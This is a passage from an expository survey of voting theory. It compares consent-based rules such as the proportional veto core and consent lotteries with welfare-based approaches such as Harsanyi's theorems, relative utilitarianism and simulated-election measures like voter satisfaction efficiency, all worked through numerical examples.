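A ranking shows which options a voter likes least, but not which ones the voter rejects. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the proportional veto core contains only an option that nobody accepts. Ten voters choose among 11 options. Each voter rejects a different one of the first ten options and ranks it last. They all also reject the eleventh option and rank it second to last. Each voter can veto one option, so together they remove the first ten, each of which nine voters accept, and only the eleventh is left.

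In the basic version of the core that Dong and colleagues propose, voters cannot help to block an option they accept. This makes no difference in the example, because each voter vetoes an option they reject, so the eleventh option still survives. A stricter version, which gives groups more power to block and excludes any option that nobody accepts, rejects all 11. Dong and colleagues also found that proportional vetoes and broad support conflict in practice. In all nine survey datasets on political elections that they studied, the basic version included an option that fewer than half the voters accepted. Requiring majority acceptance did not reliably protect minorities. In 37 of 60 cases based on a survey about who should receive donated kidneys, it let through an option that a group could have blocked with its proportional vetoes.

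Other researchers treat the balance between majorities and minorities as adjustable. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) discusses a family of rules that weight each option by how many voters rank it among their top *k*. A group can block an option if its share of the voters and the combined weight of the options it prefers add up to more than 1. When *k* is 1, only first choices count, so A has a weight of 0.55, B has 0 and C has 0.45, and only A survives. The 45 cannot block A, because their share of the voters (0.45) and the combined weight of B and C (0.45) add up to only 0.9. When *k* is 2, A, B and C have weights of 0.275, 0.5 and 0.225, and only B survives. When *k* is 3, every option has the same weight, and the result is Moulin's core again. The idea of consent gives no reason to choose one *k* over another.

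### Consent to another person's claim

"Consent rule" is a technical term from Samet and Schmeidler's *Between liberalism and democracy* (2003). In their model, a group decides which of its members qualify for something, such as standing for office. Every member gives a yes-or-no opinion on every member, including themselves. The rule applies two quotas, *s* and *t*. If you think you qualify, you qualify only if at least *s* people agree, counting yourself. If you think you do not qualify, you fail to qualify only if at least *t* people agree.

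Samet and Schmeidler proved that a rule has this form exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Monotonicity: gaining support never costs a member their qualification.
- Independence: whether a member qualifies depends only on opinions about that member.
- Symmetry: the rule does not depend on members' names.

Monotonicity requires *s* + *t* to be no more than *n* + 2 in a group of *n* people. Suppose a group of ten used quotas of *s* = 8 and *t* = 6, which add up to more than 12. If you and four others think you do not qualify, that is only five of the six votes needed to exclude you, so you qualify. If you then change your mind, six people support you, but you now need eight, so you lose your qualification by supporting yourself.

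Within that limit, the conditions allow any quotas. If both are 1, each person decides for themselves. If *s* is *n* and *t* is 1, a member needs everyone's consent to qualify. In an earlier version of the paper, Samet and Schmeidler (1998) also required that it make no difference whether the group votes on who qualifies or on who does not. This makes the two quotas equal, but they can still take any value from 1 to about half the group. The theorem therefore allows individual choice, majority rule and everything in between.

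Ju (2004), in *Rights and Consent*, extends the idea to rights that people can exercise only with enough consent from others, such as a right to smoke. He shows that also requiring Pareto efficiency forces the quotas for consent close to half the group. Pareto efficiency rules out an outcome if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. For example, suppose three housemates each want to smoke in their own room but object to the other two smoking. If each decides alone, all three smoke, and each gets their way on one question out of three. If a majority decides each question, nobody smokes, and each gets their way on two.

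The extra condition narrows the range of quotas by assuming that people care equally about every question. If each housemate cared three times as much about their own smoking as about each of the others', they would all prefer the arrangement in which everyone smokes. In any case, consent rules decide yes-or-no questions, so they do not choose between A, B and C.

### Lotteries that reward agreement

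A majority that can win on its own has little reason to seek anyone else's consent. Heitzig and Simmons, in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, propose letting chance decide when a group fails to agree. The simplest such method is to draw one ballot at random and elect that voter's favourite. In the 100-voter example, A would then have a 55% chance of winning and C a 45% chance.

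This lottery is worth 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 3 = 4.65 to each of the 55 voters, and 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 to each of the 45. B is worth 5 to everyone, so all 100 voters prefer B to the lottery. All of them also prefer the lottery to no decision.

But just drawing a ballot gives nobody a reason to vote for B, because B is nobody's favourite. Heitzig and Simmons's method, Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), lets voters make conditional promises. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 30 means "I will approve this option if fewer than 30% of voters do not approve it." The group works out which promises take effect, then draws a ballot. The winner is the most widely approved option among those that this ballot approves.

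Suppose all 100 voters rate their favourite at 100, B at 1 and the remaining option at 0. Each voter promises to approve B, but the promise takes effect only if fewer than 1% of voters fail to approve it. Since everyone has made the promise, everyone approves B, and B wins whichever ballot the group draws. If one voter withdrew, all the other promises would lapse and the group would return to the lottery between A and C, which would leave everyone worse off, including the voter who withdrew.

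If everyone raised their rating of B to 20, one of the 55 could refuse to approve it without breaking the agreement, and would gain a 1% chance of getting A. Low ratings remove this temptation, but they also let one stubborn voter wreck the compromise.

Heitzig and Simmons also propose the Nash Lottery, which assigns each option a probability of winning. It chooses the probabilities that maximise the sum of the logarithms of voters' average ratings, where each voter's average weights each option's rating by its probability of winning. They prove that, among rules that maximise a sum of this kind, only the one using the logarithm gives every group power in proportion to its size. In the 100-voter example, B is certain to win if voters stretch their ratings so that their favourite gets 100 and their least favourite gets 0. If voters instead report ratings in proportion to their utilities, B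 has a 42.5% chance of winning and C has 57.5%.

In simulations of more than 2.5 million group decisions, Heitzig and Simmons found that their two methods produced about as much total welfare as common methods did. But people would have to accept that chance might settle an important decision. The methods also replace the no-agreement level with the value of a lottery, which can change which options people agree to. If B were worth only 4.5 to each of the 55, they would prefer B to no decision but prefer the lottery to B. Approval voting with a threshold of 4 would elect B unanimously, while under MaxParC the 55 would have a reason to refuse it.

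### What a decisive proof would need

The table compares what each approach assumes about consent and what follows for the 100-voter example.

| What counts as consent | What the theorem assumes | Rule that follows | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an option acceptable | Voters endorse options, and one extra voter never replaces all the winners, among other conditions | Approval voting | B, with a threshold of 4 |
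| Not preferring a particular rival | Only the largest group preferring one rival matters | Minimax | A |
| No group of 64% preferring a particular rival | Voters prefer nearby policies and cluster around one centre | Any stable policy, including the average | All three are stable |
| No group using its vetoes | Vetoes depend on group size, and some option always survives | Proportional veto core | B |
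| Enough people agreeing with a member's view of themselves | Monotonicity, independence and symmetry | Consent rules, with quotas left open | Does not apply |
| Preferring a compromise to a lottery | Each voter controls an equal share of the chance of winning | MaxParC or the Nash Lottery | B under MaxParC |

A proof that consent requires one particular rule would have to define consent before anyone chooses a ballot. Minimax counts the 55 voters who prefer A to B as objecting to B, but approval voting does not. A ballot that records only rankings leaves out the fact that all 100 voters accept B. Goodin and List's defences of plurality and approval voting depend on the choice of ballot in the same way.

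The proof would also need a no-agreement level that everyone recognises, because B stops being the only option everyone accepts if failing to decide becomes bad enough or if the two groups can separate.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, show how much can depend on this starting point. They argue for majority rule because it gives a consistent ranking for the widest range of preferences, but their argument assumes that a rule must treat all options alike. If they drop that requirement but keep the independence of irrelevant alternatives, with a technical condition about ties, the successful rules include unanimity with a fixed order of precedence. Under this rule, the option that comes first in that order wins unless everyone prefers another. In the 100-voter example, whichever of A, B or C came first would win, because no option is better than another for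 everyone.

Finally, the proof would need a way to rank outcomes that lack full consent. Suppose B is no longer available. A has 55 acceptances and C has 45, so counting consent favours A, as do minimax and the proportional veto core. Requiring unanimity would leave the group without a decision, which is worth 4 to everyone. The lottery between A and C is worth more to everyone, but after the draw either 45 or 55 people would reject the outcome.

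Dong and colleagues have come closest to combining the main ideas. Their rule requires a majority to accept an option, lets minorities block options, and excludes any option that someone rejects if everyone accepts another. A minority's power to block options depends on how many people accept the option it opposes. Ten voters can veto about 11% of the options if the other 90 accept the option they oppose, and 45 voters can veto about 82% if the other 55 accept it. With a threshold of 4, the rule selects only B in the 100-voter example. In other cases it can select several options or none, and Dong and colleagues do not prove that it is the only rule that meets their three aims. They also leave open whether a similar rule exists for groups that want to require two-thirds acceptance instead of a majority.

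Research published as recently as November 2026 extends these definitions. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), for example, applies proportional vetoes to the election of committees. None of the work surveyed here derives a single voting rule from consent alone. This finding describes the literature and is not an impossibility theorem like Arrow's. Someone could still propose conditions that single out one rule, but they would have to persuade people who mean different things by consent to accept them.

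## The case for total welfare, and the problem of comparing utilities

Consent leads to several voting rules because people define it in different ways. Total welfare looks more definite, since the group adds up everyone's utilities and chooses the option with the largest sum. In the 100-voter example that option is C, with 615 units. But 55 of the voters get 3 units each under C and would get 4 if the group made no decision. The best-known reply to these voters is to ask what they would choose if they did not know which side they were on.

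### An equal chance of being anyone

Suppose you are about to become one of the 100 voters, with an equal chance of becoming each. Under A, you have a 55% chance of getting 6 and a 45% chance of getting nothing, which is worth 3.3 on average. B is worth 5 whoever you become. C is worth 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 10 = 6.15 on average. These averages are the totals divided by 100, so a person who maximises expected utility in this position always chooses the option with the greatest total welfare.

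The economist John Harsanyi published this argument in 1953. He thought moral impartiality amounts to making such a choice, because people cannot favour their own interests if they do not know which interests are theirs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, stress that when you imagine being someone else, you must take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, a condition many accounts leave out. Someone who hates opera, for example, should value an opera lover's evening at the theatre as the opera lover does.

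The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar device but argued that people in this position should choose the option under which the worst-off person does best. They would then choose B, where the worst-off voter gets 5, over C (3) and A (0). This rule is very cautious. In a country of a million people, it would mean rejecting an option that raised 999,999 of them from 5 to 10 because it lowered the last one from 5 to 4.9.

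The equal-chance argument has two weaknesses even for someone who accepts ordinary expected utility. First, the 55 can grant that they would have chosen C without knowing which side they would be on, and still point out that they never made that choice. Second, you need a single scale to compare being one person with being another. To prefer C, you have to judge that the 10 units one of the 45 would get are worth more than the 6 that one of the 55 would get under A, and two impartial people could disagree about this.

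Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, tries to avoid the second weakness by assuming that the choosers are selfish. Delegates to a constitutional convention choose a voting rule for future elections, and each expects to be equally likely to hold the views on any future ballot. Each therefore wants the winner to have the highest average score, and they unanimously choose a rule that adds up scores. Hillinger says the argument assumes that people in a society have similar tastes. Like Buchanan and Tullock's argument for choosing a threshold before knowing what the group will vote on, the argument has little force for someone who already expects to be in the minority. It also assumes that a score of 7 on a stranger's ballot is worth the same to the delegate as a 7 on their own.

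### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi gave another argument, which does not ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by their expected utility.
- The group's ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. (This is a Pareto condition.)

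Harsanyi proved that the group must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

The proof is short for two people, whom we can call Ann and Bob. Give each a scale on which their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. An outcome has a utility of 0.7 for Ann if she is indifferent between it and a 70% chance of her best outcome with a 30% chance of her worst. Let *W*(*x*, *y*) be the group's utility when Ann's is *x* and Bob's is *y*, and set *W*(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

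- On heads, Ann gets *x* and Bob gets *y*. On tails, both get 0.
- On heads, Ann gets *x* and Bob gets 0. On tails, Ann gets 0 and Bob gets *y*.

In both tosses Ann has an even chance of *x* or 0, and Bob has an even chance of *y* or 0. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good for the group. The group's utility for a toss is the average of its utilities for heads and tails, so

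*W*(*x*, *y*) = *W*(*x*, 0) + *W*(0, *y*).

Ann is also indifferent between getting *x* for sure and having a chance *x* of her best outcome, with her worst outcome otherwise. If Bob gets 0 in any case, the group must be indifferent too, which means that *W*(*x*, 0) = *x* × *W*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob. Writing *a* for *W*(1, 0) and *b* for *W*(0, 1), we get

*W*(*x*, *y*) = *ax* + *by*.

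As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, this version of the proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob.

The weight *a* is how good it is for the group if Ann gets her best outcome while Bob gets his worst. The Pareto condition makes both weights positive, but the premises don't imply that they are equal or provide a way to find them. In the 100-voter example, suppose we scale each voter's utilities from 0 to 1, then give each of the 55 a weight of 1 and each of the 45 a weight of *b*. A has the greatest weighted sum if *b* is below about 0.81, B if *b* is between 0.81 and 1.63, and C if *b* is higher. The original utilities correspond to a *b* of about 3.33, because the difference between the best and worst options is 10 units for each of the 45 and 3 for each of the 55. So someone can accept Harsanyi's theorem and support any of the three options.

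The economist Peter Diamond rejected one of the premises in 1967, arguing that the group's ranking need not follow expected utility. Suppose there is only one dose of a medicine, and Ann and Bob would benefit equally from it. The expected total benefit is the same whether a doctor gives the dose to Ann or tosses a coin to decide who gets it, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer.

The Pareto condition also causes trouble when people have different beliefs. Suppose manufacturers support a tariff because they are sure it will raise prices, and shoppers support it because they are sure it will lower them. Everyone expects to gain, so the condition favours the tariff, although the two groups cannot both be right. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people should have the final say on their tastes but not on questions of fact.

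### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports maximising total welfare, and John Weymark later formalised Sen's objection. Harsanyi's utilities come from people's choices between lotteries, and welfare might rise and fall with these utilities without being proportional to them.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a person whose utility is the square root of their wellbeing. If two such people have 5 units of wellbeing each, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other has none, they add up to about 3.16. Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal division even though total wellbeing is 10 in both cases. His premises would then support giving priority to people who are worse off (prioritarianism) instead of maximising total wellbeing.

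According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen wrote that one of Harsanyi's theorems was about utilitarianism only "in a rather limited sense", and that another was "primarily a representation theorem". They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept this criticism without examining it closely, while those who used utilitarian methods did little to answer it.

Harsanyi replied that if we choose policies by adding up these utilities but refuse to call them welfare, we are engaged in an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right not to be troubled by it. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "wellbeing" were not definite enough to settle how much better one outcome was than another. Such comparisons were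 like saying that one box is twice the size of another without specifying whether "size" means side length, face area or volume. If there was no earlier measure for Harsanyi to get wrong, he was free to adopt one based on lotteries.

Greaves's reply is persuasive only if the other ways of measuring wellbeing are no better. One is to ask how many years in a given condition would be as good as a year in good health, which assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. Another is to count the smallest improvements a person can notice, which gives more weight to people who notice finer differences. Both rely on assumptions that people can reasonably reject, so they are no better than the lottery method.

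Another reply is to accept that wellbeing has its own scale but argue that people ought to be neutral about risks to it. Utility would then be proportional to wellbeing, apart from a constant, and Harsanyi's sum would measure total wellbeing. But neutrality implies that an even chance of doubling your wellbeing or losing all of it is as good for you as keeping what you have, which is hard to believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. If wellbeing is comparable and the theorem's premises hold, treating people impartially requires everyone to have the same attitude to risks to their wellbeing, and neutrality is the least arbitrary one. They admit that such uniformity is also hard to believe, so this could equally be a reason to doubt the premises.

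Even if Sen is right, anyone who accepts the theorem's premises and treats people impartially must, to be consistent, take the same attitude to inequality between people as to risk in a single life. If they would refuse to gamble their own wellbeing on double or nothing, they should also object to doubling one person's wellbeing by taking away all of another's.

The debate is unresolved. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that a proposal by John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not think the proposal answered the objection. Greaves accepts that the theorem still does not determine the weights. Anyone who wants to add up voters' utilities has to deal with that problem, whichever side is right about the meaning of "wellbeing".

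### Putting voters on the same scale

Expected utility theory lets us compare one person's gains with each other, but it provides no unit that two people share. We can multiply all of Ann's utilities by 10, or add 50 to them, without changing any choice she would make. Adding 50 raises every option's total equally, so it doesn't affect which option wins, but multiplying by 10 makes Ann count for ten times as much in the sum. Tripling the utilities of the 55 voters changed the welfare winner from C to B.

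One solution is to give each voter's least favourite option a 0 and their favourite a 1, and place the rest in between in proportion. Voters who used the whole ballot scale stretched their scores in the same way, which led score voting to elect B.

| Option | Rescaled utility to each of 55 voters | Rescaled utility to each of 45 voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 55 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.5 | 59.2 |
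| C | 0 | 1 | 45 |

B now has the greatest total and C the smallest. Choosing the option with the greatest total on this scale is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) showed in *Relative Utilitarianism* that it is the only method that meets a weakened version of Arrow's conditions when people have preferences over lotteries.

An earlier working paper, *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon 1995), derives the method from conditions that do not explicitly compare people. One extends the Pareto condition to groups, so that if society divides into two groups and both favour an option, society does too. Another is anonymity, which requires that swapping two people's preferences makes no difference. Dhillon identifies anonymity as the condition that introduces comparisons between people, because it rules out using different scales for different people.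 Tilman Börgers and Yan-Min Choo later found a counterexample to one of the results the published version relies on, and it is an open question whether that version's main theorem is correct.

*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) takes a simpler route, starting from Harsanyi's theorem and adding a condition for cases where two people disagree and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another by the difference in the chance of getting that person's best outcome instead of their worst. Suppose a change raises Ann's chance of her best outcome from 50% to 60% and lowers Bob's from 50% to 40%. Under the condition, these effects cancel out. Ann's weight times 0.1 must therefore equal Bob's weight times 0.1 in the weighted sum, so their weights are equal. The same argument works for any two people.

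The condition does not prove that Ann's gain and Bob's loss are the same amount of wellbeing. Karni and Weymark say that treating them as equal is a moral judgement. Doing so treats people as if they all had the same capacity for wellbeing, even if they do not. Karni and Weymark cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that this assumption rests on ethics, not science. They also concede that their arguments for this particular measure are open to dispute.

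I find it easiest to see the appeal of such a judgement by comparing it with one person, one vote.

Rescaling gives each voter the same range of influence over the result, however strongly they feel. That is an argument from fairness, and the rescaled total measures wellbeing only if people have about the same amount at stake. If the original utilities in the example are comparable, rescaling hides that the 45 have more than three times as much at stake as the 55, and it elects an option with 115 fewer units of welfare than C.

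Rescaled totals also depend on which options are available. Suppose we add an option D that is worth nothing to anyone. D is now the least favourite option of the 55, so C rises from 0 to 0.5 on their scale and B from 0.67 to 0.83. The totals become 55 for A, 68.3 for B and 72.5 for C, so adding D makes C win.

Arrow rejected this kind of rescaling for the same reason. In his example, two people give *x* a utility of 1, *y* 0.9 and *z* 0, while a third gives *y* 1, *x* 0.5 and *z* 0. The totals favour *y* by 2.8 to 2.5. If we remove *z* and rescale, *x* wins by 2 to 1. Dhillon and Mertens accept this dependence on the available options as a consequence of basing comparisons on preferences alone. On that approach, the only way to tell whether one person prefers *x* to *y* more strongly than another does is to see how each compares *x* and *y* with other options.

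Hillinger answers Arrow by proposing that voters score options on a scale independent of those options, as a ruler is independent of the sticks it measures. Removing *z* would then change nobody's scores for *x* and *y*. But rulers agree because they are copies of one standard length, and voters have no standard unit of wellbeing to copy. Hillinger also recognises that when only two options remain, voters have a strong incentive to give one the top score and the other the bottom score. If they do, they rescale their own scores on the ballot, and the option with more supporters wins. That result maximises total welfare only if both sides have equal stakes on average.

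### When errors cancel out in large electorates

Perhaps we do not need to compare people's utilities precisely. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013) assumes that utilities are comparable in principle but that nobody knows the correct conversion factor for each voter. We also observe each voter's utilities with some error, since people misjudge what is good for them. If we average the observed utilities anyway, the errors tend to cancel out in a large electorate.

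Pivato's theorem has three conditions:

- Voters' conversion factors are independent of each other, have the same expected value and do not vary too widely.
- The errors for any option are independent across voters, average out to zero and do not vary too widely. They are also independent of the conversion factors.
- The average squared utility of each option stays below some limit *M*².

Let *s*² be the largest variance of the conversion factors and *e*² the largest variance of the errors. Suppose we will tolerate a loss of at most *d* in average welfare, and a probability *p* of losing more than that. An electorate is large enough if it has at least

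8(*M*²*s*² + *e*²) / (*pd*²)

voters. In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, *M* is 5, *s*² is 1 and *e*² is 5. With 600,000 voters, there is a 99% chance that the option with the highest observed average is within 0.2 units of the best one, or about 1% of the range of utilities. Halving the tolerated loss would require four times as many voters.

The result also applies to relative utilitarianism. If voters report their rescaled utilities accurately, each voter's conversion factor is the amount they have at stake, and the required number falls to 8*s*²/(*pd*²). Stakes can then differ widely between voters, as long as supporters of one option do not systematically have more at stake than supporters of another.

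The 100-voter example does not meet this condition, because everyone who favours C has 10 units at stake and everyone who favours A has 3. With 55 million and 45 million voters instead of 55 and 45, the rescaled total would still elect B, and average welfare would still be 1.15 units lower than under C. Averaging over a larger electorate does not remove shared errors either, such as when a misleading campaign makes most voters overestimate the same candidate.

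Under similar conditions, Pivato shows that a voting rule can find an option with nearly the greatest welfare even from ballots that contain little information. Suppose each voter's utilities are random draws from the same distribution, assigned to the options in the order of that voter's ranking. With three options and a symmetric distribution, the Borda count does nearly as well as possible in a large electorate. With more options, the best points for each place depend on the distribution. For seven options and a normal distribution, on a scale from −1 to 1, second place should get 0.56 points, whereas the Borda count gives it 0.67. Approval voting does well if voters divide the options into good and bad ones, and the utilities of all the good ones are drawn from one distribution and those of all the bad ones from another.

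For Condorcet's method, the condition is easier to check. It uses the difference between each voter's utilities for two options. A majority prefers the option with more total welfare whenever the median and the mean of these differences have the same sign. If this holds for every pair of options, there is a Condorcet winner and it has the greatest total welfare. In the example it fails for A and C, because the median difference favours A by 3 units while the mean favours C by 2.85 units.

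Pivato's results mostly assume honest voters. Relative utilitarianism stops people from exaggerating beyond the ends of the scale, but a strategic voter's best response is still to give every option either 0 or 1. The method then becomes approval voting.

### What a voter's utility measures

So far we have treated a voter's utility as their wellbeing under an outcome. A voter's ballot score could also express how pleased they would be if a candidate won, or how good they think the candidate would be for everyone. These can differ. For example, a retired voter may think a tax rise would be good for the country, expect it to make them poorer, and be delighted if the party behind it wins.

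Hillinger wants voters to be able to express all of these. His case for what he calls utilitarian voting rests on three conditions:

- Every ballot uses the same fixed scale.
- The option with the greatest total score wins.
- Each voter may give any score on the scale to any option.

Approval voting and score voting meet these conditions, and Hillinger prefers a scale of −1, 0 and 1. Plurality fails because a voter can give a 1 to only one candidate. Hillinger compares this to sorting a pile of sticks by whether they are longer than a metre, but being allowed to count only one as longer. He points out that schools, companies and pollsters all let people score things freely and then average the scores.

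This is a good argument against restricting ballots, but it doesn't show that the totals measure welfare. When several teachers mark an essay, their average mark estimates the quality of the essay, not how much the teachers benefit from it. To get from scores to welfare, Hillinger adds the condition that we can interpret the scores as voters' utilities. An earlier version, *Utilitarian Collective Choice and Voting* (Hillinger 2004), notes that a shared scale with fixed ends gives all voters the same power over the outcome. However, some voters may have much more at stake than others.

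Adding up satisfaction with the winner has a similar problem. A voter may be delighted when a candidate wins and then suffer for years under that candidate's policies. Satisfaction also depends on what people expected, so supporters of a party that never wins may be content with a result that does little for them. A simulation or survey that records satisfaction can measure how well a rule pleases voters, but we need further evidence to conclude that the rule makes their lives better.

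If voters report judgements of the common good, each score is already an estimate of everyone's welfare. Suppose all 100 voters in the example know the utilities in the table and score the options by total welfare. They all put C first, and adding up their scores just counts the same estimate 100 times. Averaging their judgements can help when voters have different information and make independent mistakes, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. But the result then depends on how well the majority understands other people's lives. If most voters underestimate how much a policy would hurt a small group, that group's more accurate scores will barely affect the average.

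Mixing the two kinds of score causes a different error. Suppose ten residents vote on installing a lift that would make three of them better off by 4 units each and the other seven worse off by 2 units each. Total wellbeing would fall by 2. Now suppose two of the seven sympathise with their neighbours and report a gain of 4 instead of a loss of 2. The reported total becomes 5 × 4 − 5 × 2 = 10, and the group installs the lift. If the neighbours' happiness really made those two residents 4 units better off, the decision would be correct. If they were only voting for what they thought was right, the total includes their neighbours' interests more than once and omits their own.

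The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what a person gets themselves, from external preferences, about what other people get. One of his examples is a choice between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, adding their support counts the swimmers' interests a second time.

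Hostile preferences are a worse problem for total welfare. Suppose ten members of a despised minority would each gain 5 units from a public service, and 90 other people would each gain 1 unit if the minority went without it. Denying the service gives the higher total, 90 units to 50. Dworkin argued that utilitarianism is attractive because it treats people as equals, and that it stops doing so when some people lose because of what others think they deserve.

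Harsanyi agreed in part, and excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the sum. The exclusion is hard to apply to voting because a ballot records only one number for each option. Nobody can tell from that number how much comes from concern for others, dislike of them or self-interest, and the voters themselves may not know. The distinction between these motives can also be unclear. For example, a parent's wish for a good school is partly about the child and partly about the parent's own life.

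### Sacrificing a minority

Even if we could measure wellbeing perfectly and leave out every hostile preference, the greatest total could require a few people to suffer so that many others gain a little. Suppose a proposal would take away ten people's liberty, which lowers their wellbeing by 20 units each, and raise the wellbeing of 90 others by 3 units each. The total rises by 270 − 200 = 70 units, but the ten can complain that nobody has compensated them. Rawls's version of this complaint is that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person. I may accept pain at the dentist to avoid more pain later, because I am the one who benefits, but the ten lose their liberty so that other people can benefit.

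A supporter of total welfare can reply that the rival standards don't protect the ten either. Majority rule and a count of acceptances would both pass the proposal however much the ten lost, while the welfare standard would reject it if the 90 gained only 1 unit each. In the original example, a majority loses out under C, so maximising total welfare can also protect a minority with a great deal at stake.

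Another reply to the ten follows from the equal-chance argument. If people move between the winning and losing sides from one decision to the next, nearly everyone gains in the long run from a policy of always maximising the total. Over ten decisions like the one between B and C, a voter who is in the larger group 55% of the time can expect 61.5 units from always choosing C and 50 from always choosing B. But a voter who is in the larger group every time gets 30 from C, less than the 40 they would get if nothing were ever decided. The reply therefore fails for people who are always on the losing side, who need it most.

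Other supporters of welfare maximise something other than the total. They can give extra weight to people who are badly off, as prioritarians do, or use a measure such as Nash welfare or the welfare of the worst-off person. They can also keep the total but protect certain rights from any vote, as defenders of consent usually do to protect minorities.

Rescaling makes the problem worse. With only two options, everyone's rescaled stake is 1, so relative utilitarianism gives the same result as majority rule. Rescaling avoids having to decide whose stakes are larger, but it also removes the minority's only protection in the sum, which was that larger stakes counted for more.

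## Scoring voting rules by simulated elections

Anyone who wants a voting rule to maximise total welfare needs to know how much welfare each rule loses. We cannot measure this from real elections, because ballots do not record voters' utilities on a common scale. Since the 1970s, researchers have therefore simulated electorates on a computer. They assign the voters' utilities themselves, so they can try many rules on the same voters and compare the winners by total welfare.

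### One simulated election

Most studies follow the same steps:

1. Draw voters and candidates at random.
2. Give each voter a utility for each candidate.
3. Turn the utilities into ballots, which may be honest or strategic.
4. Find the winner under each rule.
5. Subtract the winner's total welfare from the best candidate's.
6. Repeat thousands or millions of times and take the average.

Suppose the program draws 12 voters and three candidates who differ on a single issue, with positions from 0 to 10. Candidates L, M and R are at 2, 5 and 8. A voter's utility for a candidate is 10 minus the distance between them.

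| Candidate | Utility to each of 5 voters at 2 | Utility to each of 3 voters at 6 | Utility to each of 4 voters at 8 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 6 | 4 | 84 |
| M | 7 | 9 | 7 | 90 |
| R | 4 | 8 | 10 | 84 |

If everyone votes honestly, plurality elects L with 5 votes, against 4 for R and 3 for M. Instant-runoff voting, also called ranked-choice voting or the Hare rule, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the next candidate on each, until someone has a majority. Here it eliminates M and elects R by 7 to 5. The Borda count and Condorcet's method both elect M. Approval voting also elects M if voters approve every candidate they consider at least as good as the average of the three. Plurality and instant runoff therefore lose 6 units each, or half a unit per voter, and the other three rules lose nothing.

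Simulating strategic ballots requires assumptions about what voters know. If everyone expects a close plurality race between L and R, the three voters at 6 switch from M to R, and R wins. If everyone expects a close race between L and M, the four voters at 8 switch from R to M, and M wins. Strategic voting leaves total welfare at 84 in the first case and raises it to 90 in the second, although the voters' preferences are the same in both.

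Researchers cannot avoid the problem by testing only rules that never reward strategy. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a rule allows three or more winners and does not use chance, either one voter is a dictator or voters can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Gibbard's version covers every kind of ballot and shows that, under any such rule without a dictator, some voters have no single ballot that serves them best whatever the others do.

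### From regret to a percentage

The average loss in the last step is the rule's Bayesian regret. Its size depends on the units of utility and the number of voters, so researchers often convert it to a percentage, called voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) or social utility efficiency. Let *W*(rule), *W*(best) and *W*(random) be the average welfare, over all the simulated elections, from the rule's winner, the best candidate and a candidate picked at random. Then

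VSE = [*W*(rule) − *W*(random)] / [*W*(best) − *W*(random)].

The regret of a rule is *W*(best) − *W*(rule), and the regret of a random winner is *W*(best) − *W*(random). The top of the fraction is the second of these minus the first, and the bottom is the second, so

VSE = 1 − regret(rule) / regret(random winner).

In the 100-voter example, average welfare is 3.3 under A, 5 under B and 6.15 under C. A random winner gives 4.82 on average, a regret of 1.33. Electing A gives a regret of 2.85, so it scores 1 − 2.85/1.33, or −114%. B scores 14% and C scores 100%. If we rescale each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1, B becomes the best option, A scores 32% and C scores −132%. A rule's score therefore depends on the utility scale as much as total welfare does.

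These are scores for a single election, while VSE is a ratio of averages over many elections. The difference matters when some elections have higher stakes than others. Suppose a random winner would lose 10 units in one election and 1 unit in another, while a rule loses 1 unit in the first and 2 in the second. The rule scores 90% and −100% in the separate elections, an average of −5%. But it loses 3 units in total, compared with 11 for a random winner, so its VSE is 73%.

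Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* points out that measuring from a random winner makes differences between rules look larger. Option A has 54% of C's total welfare but a VSE of −114%. Measuring from zero would be worse, though, because the zero point of utility is arbitrary. Adding 50 to everyone's utilities would raise A's share of C's welfare to 95% without changing anyone's preferences, while the VSE would stay the same. One could also compute regret for a goal other than total welfare, such as the bargaining solution that a commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on voting methods* prefers to utilitarianism.

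### Random utilities and positions on issues

The economist Robert Weber introduced the measure under the name "effectiveness". His *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978) used an electorate in which every utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The voters choose the ballots that serve them best but know nothing about how others will vote. Under plurality and the Borda count, they therefore vote honestly, and under approval voting they approve every candidate whose utility to them is above their average across all candidates.

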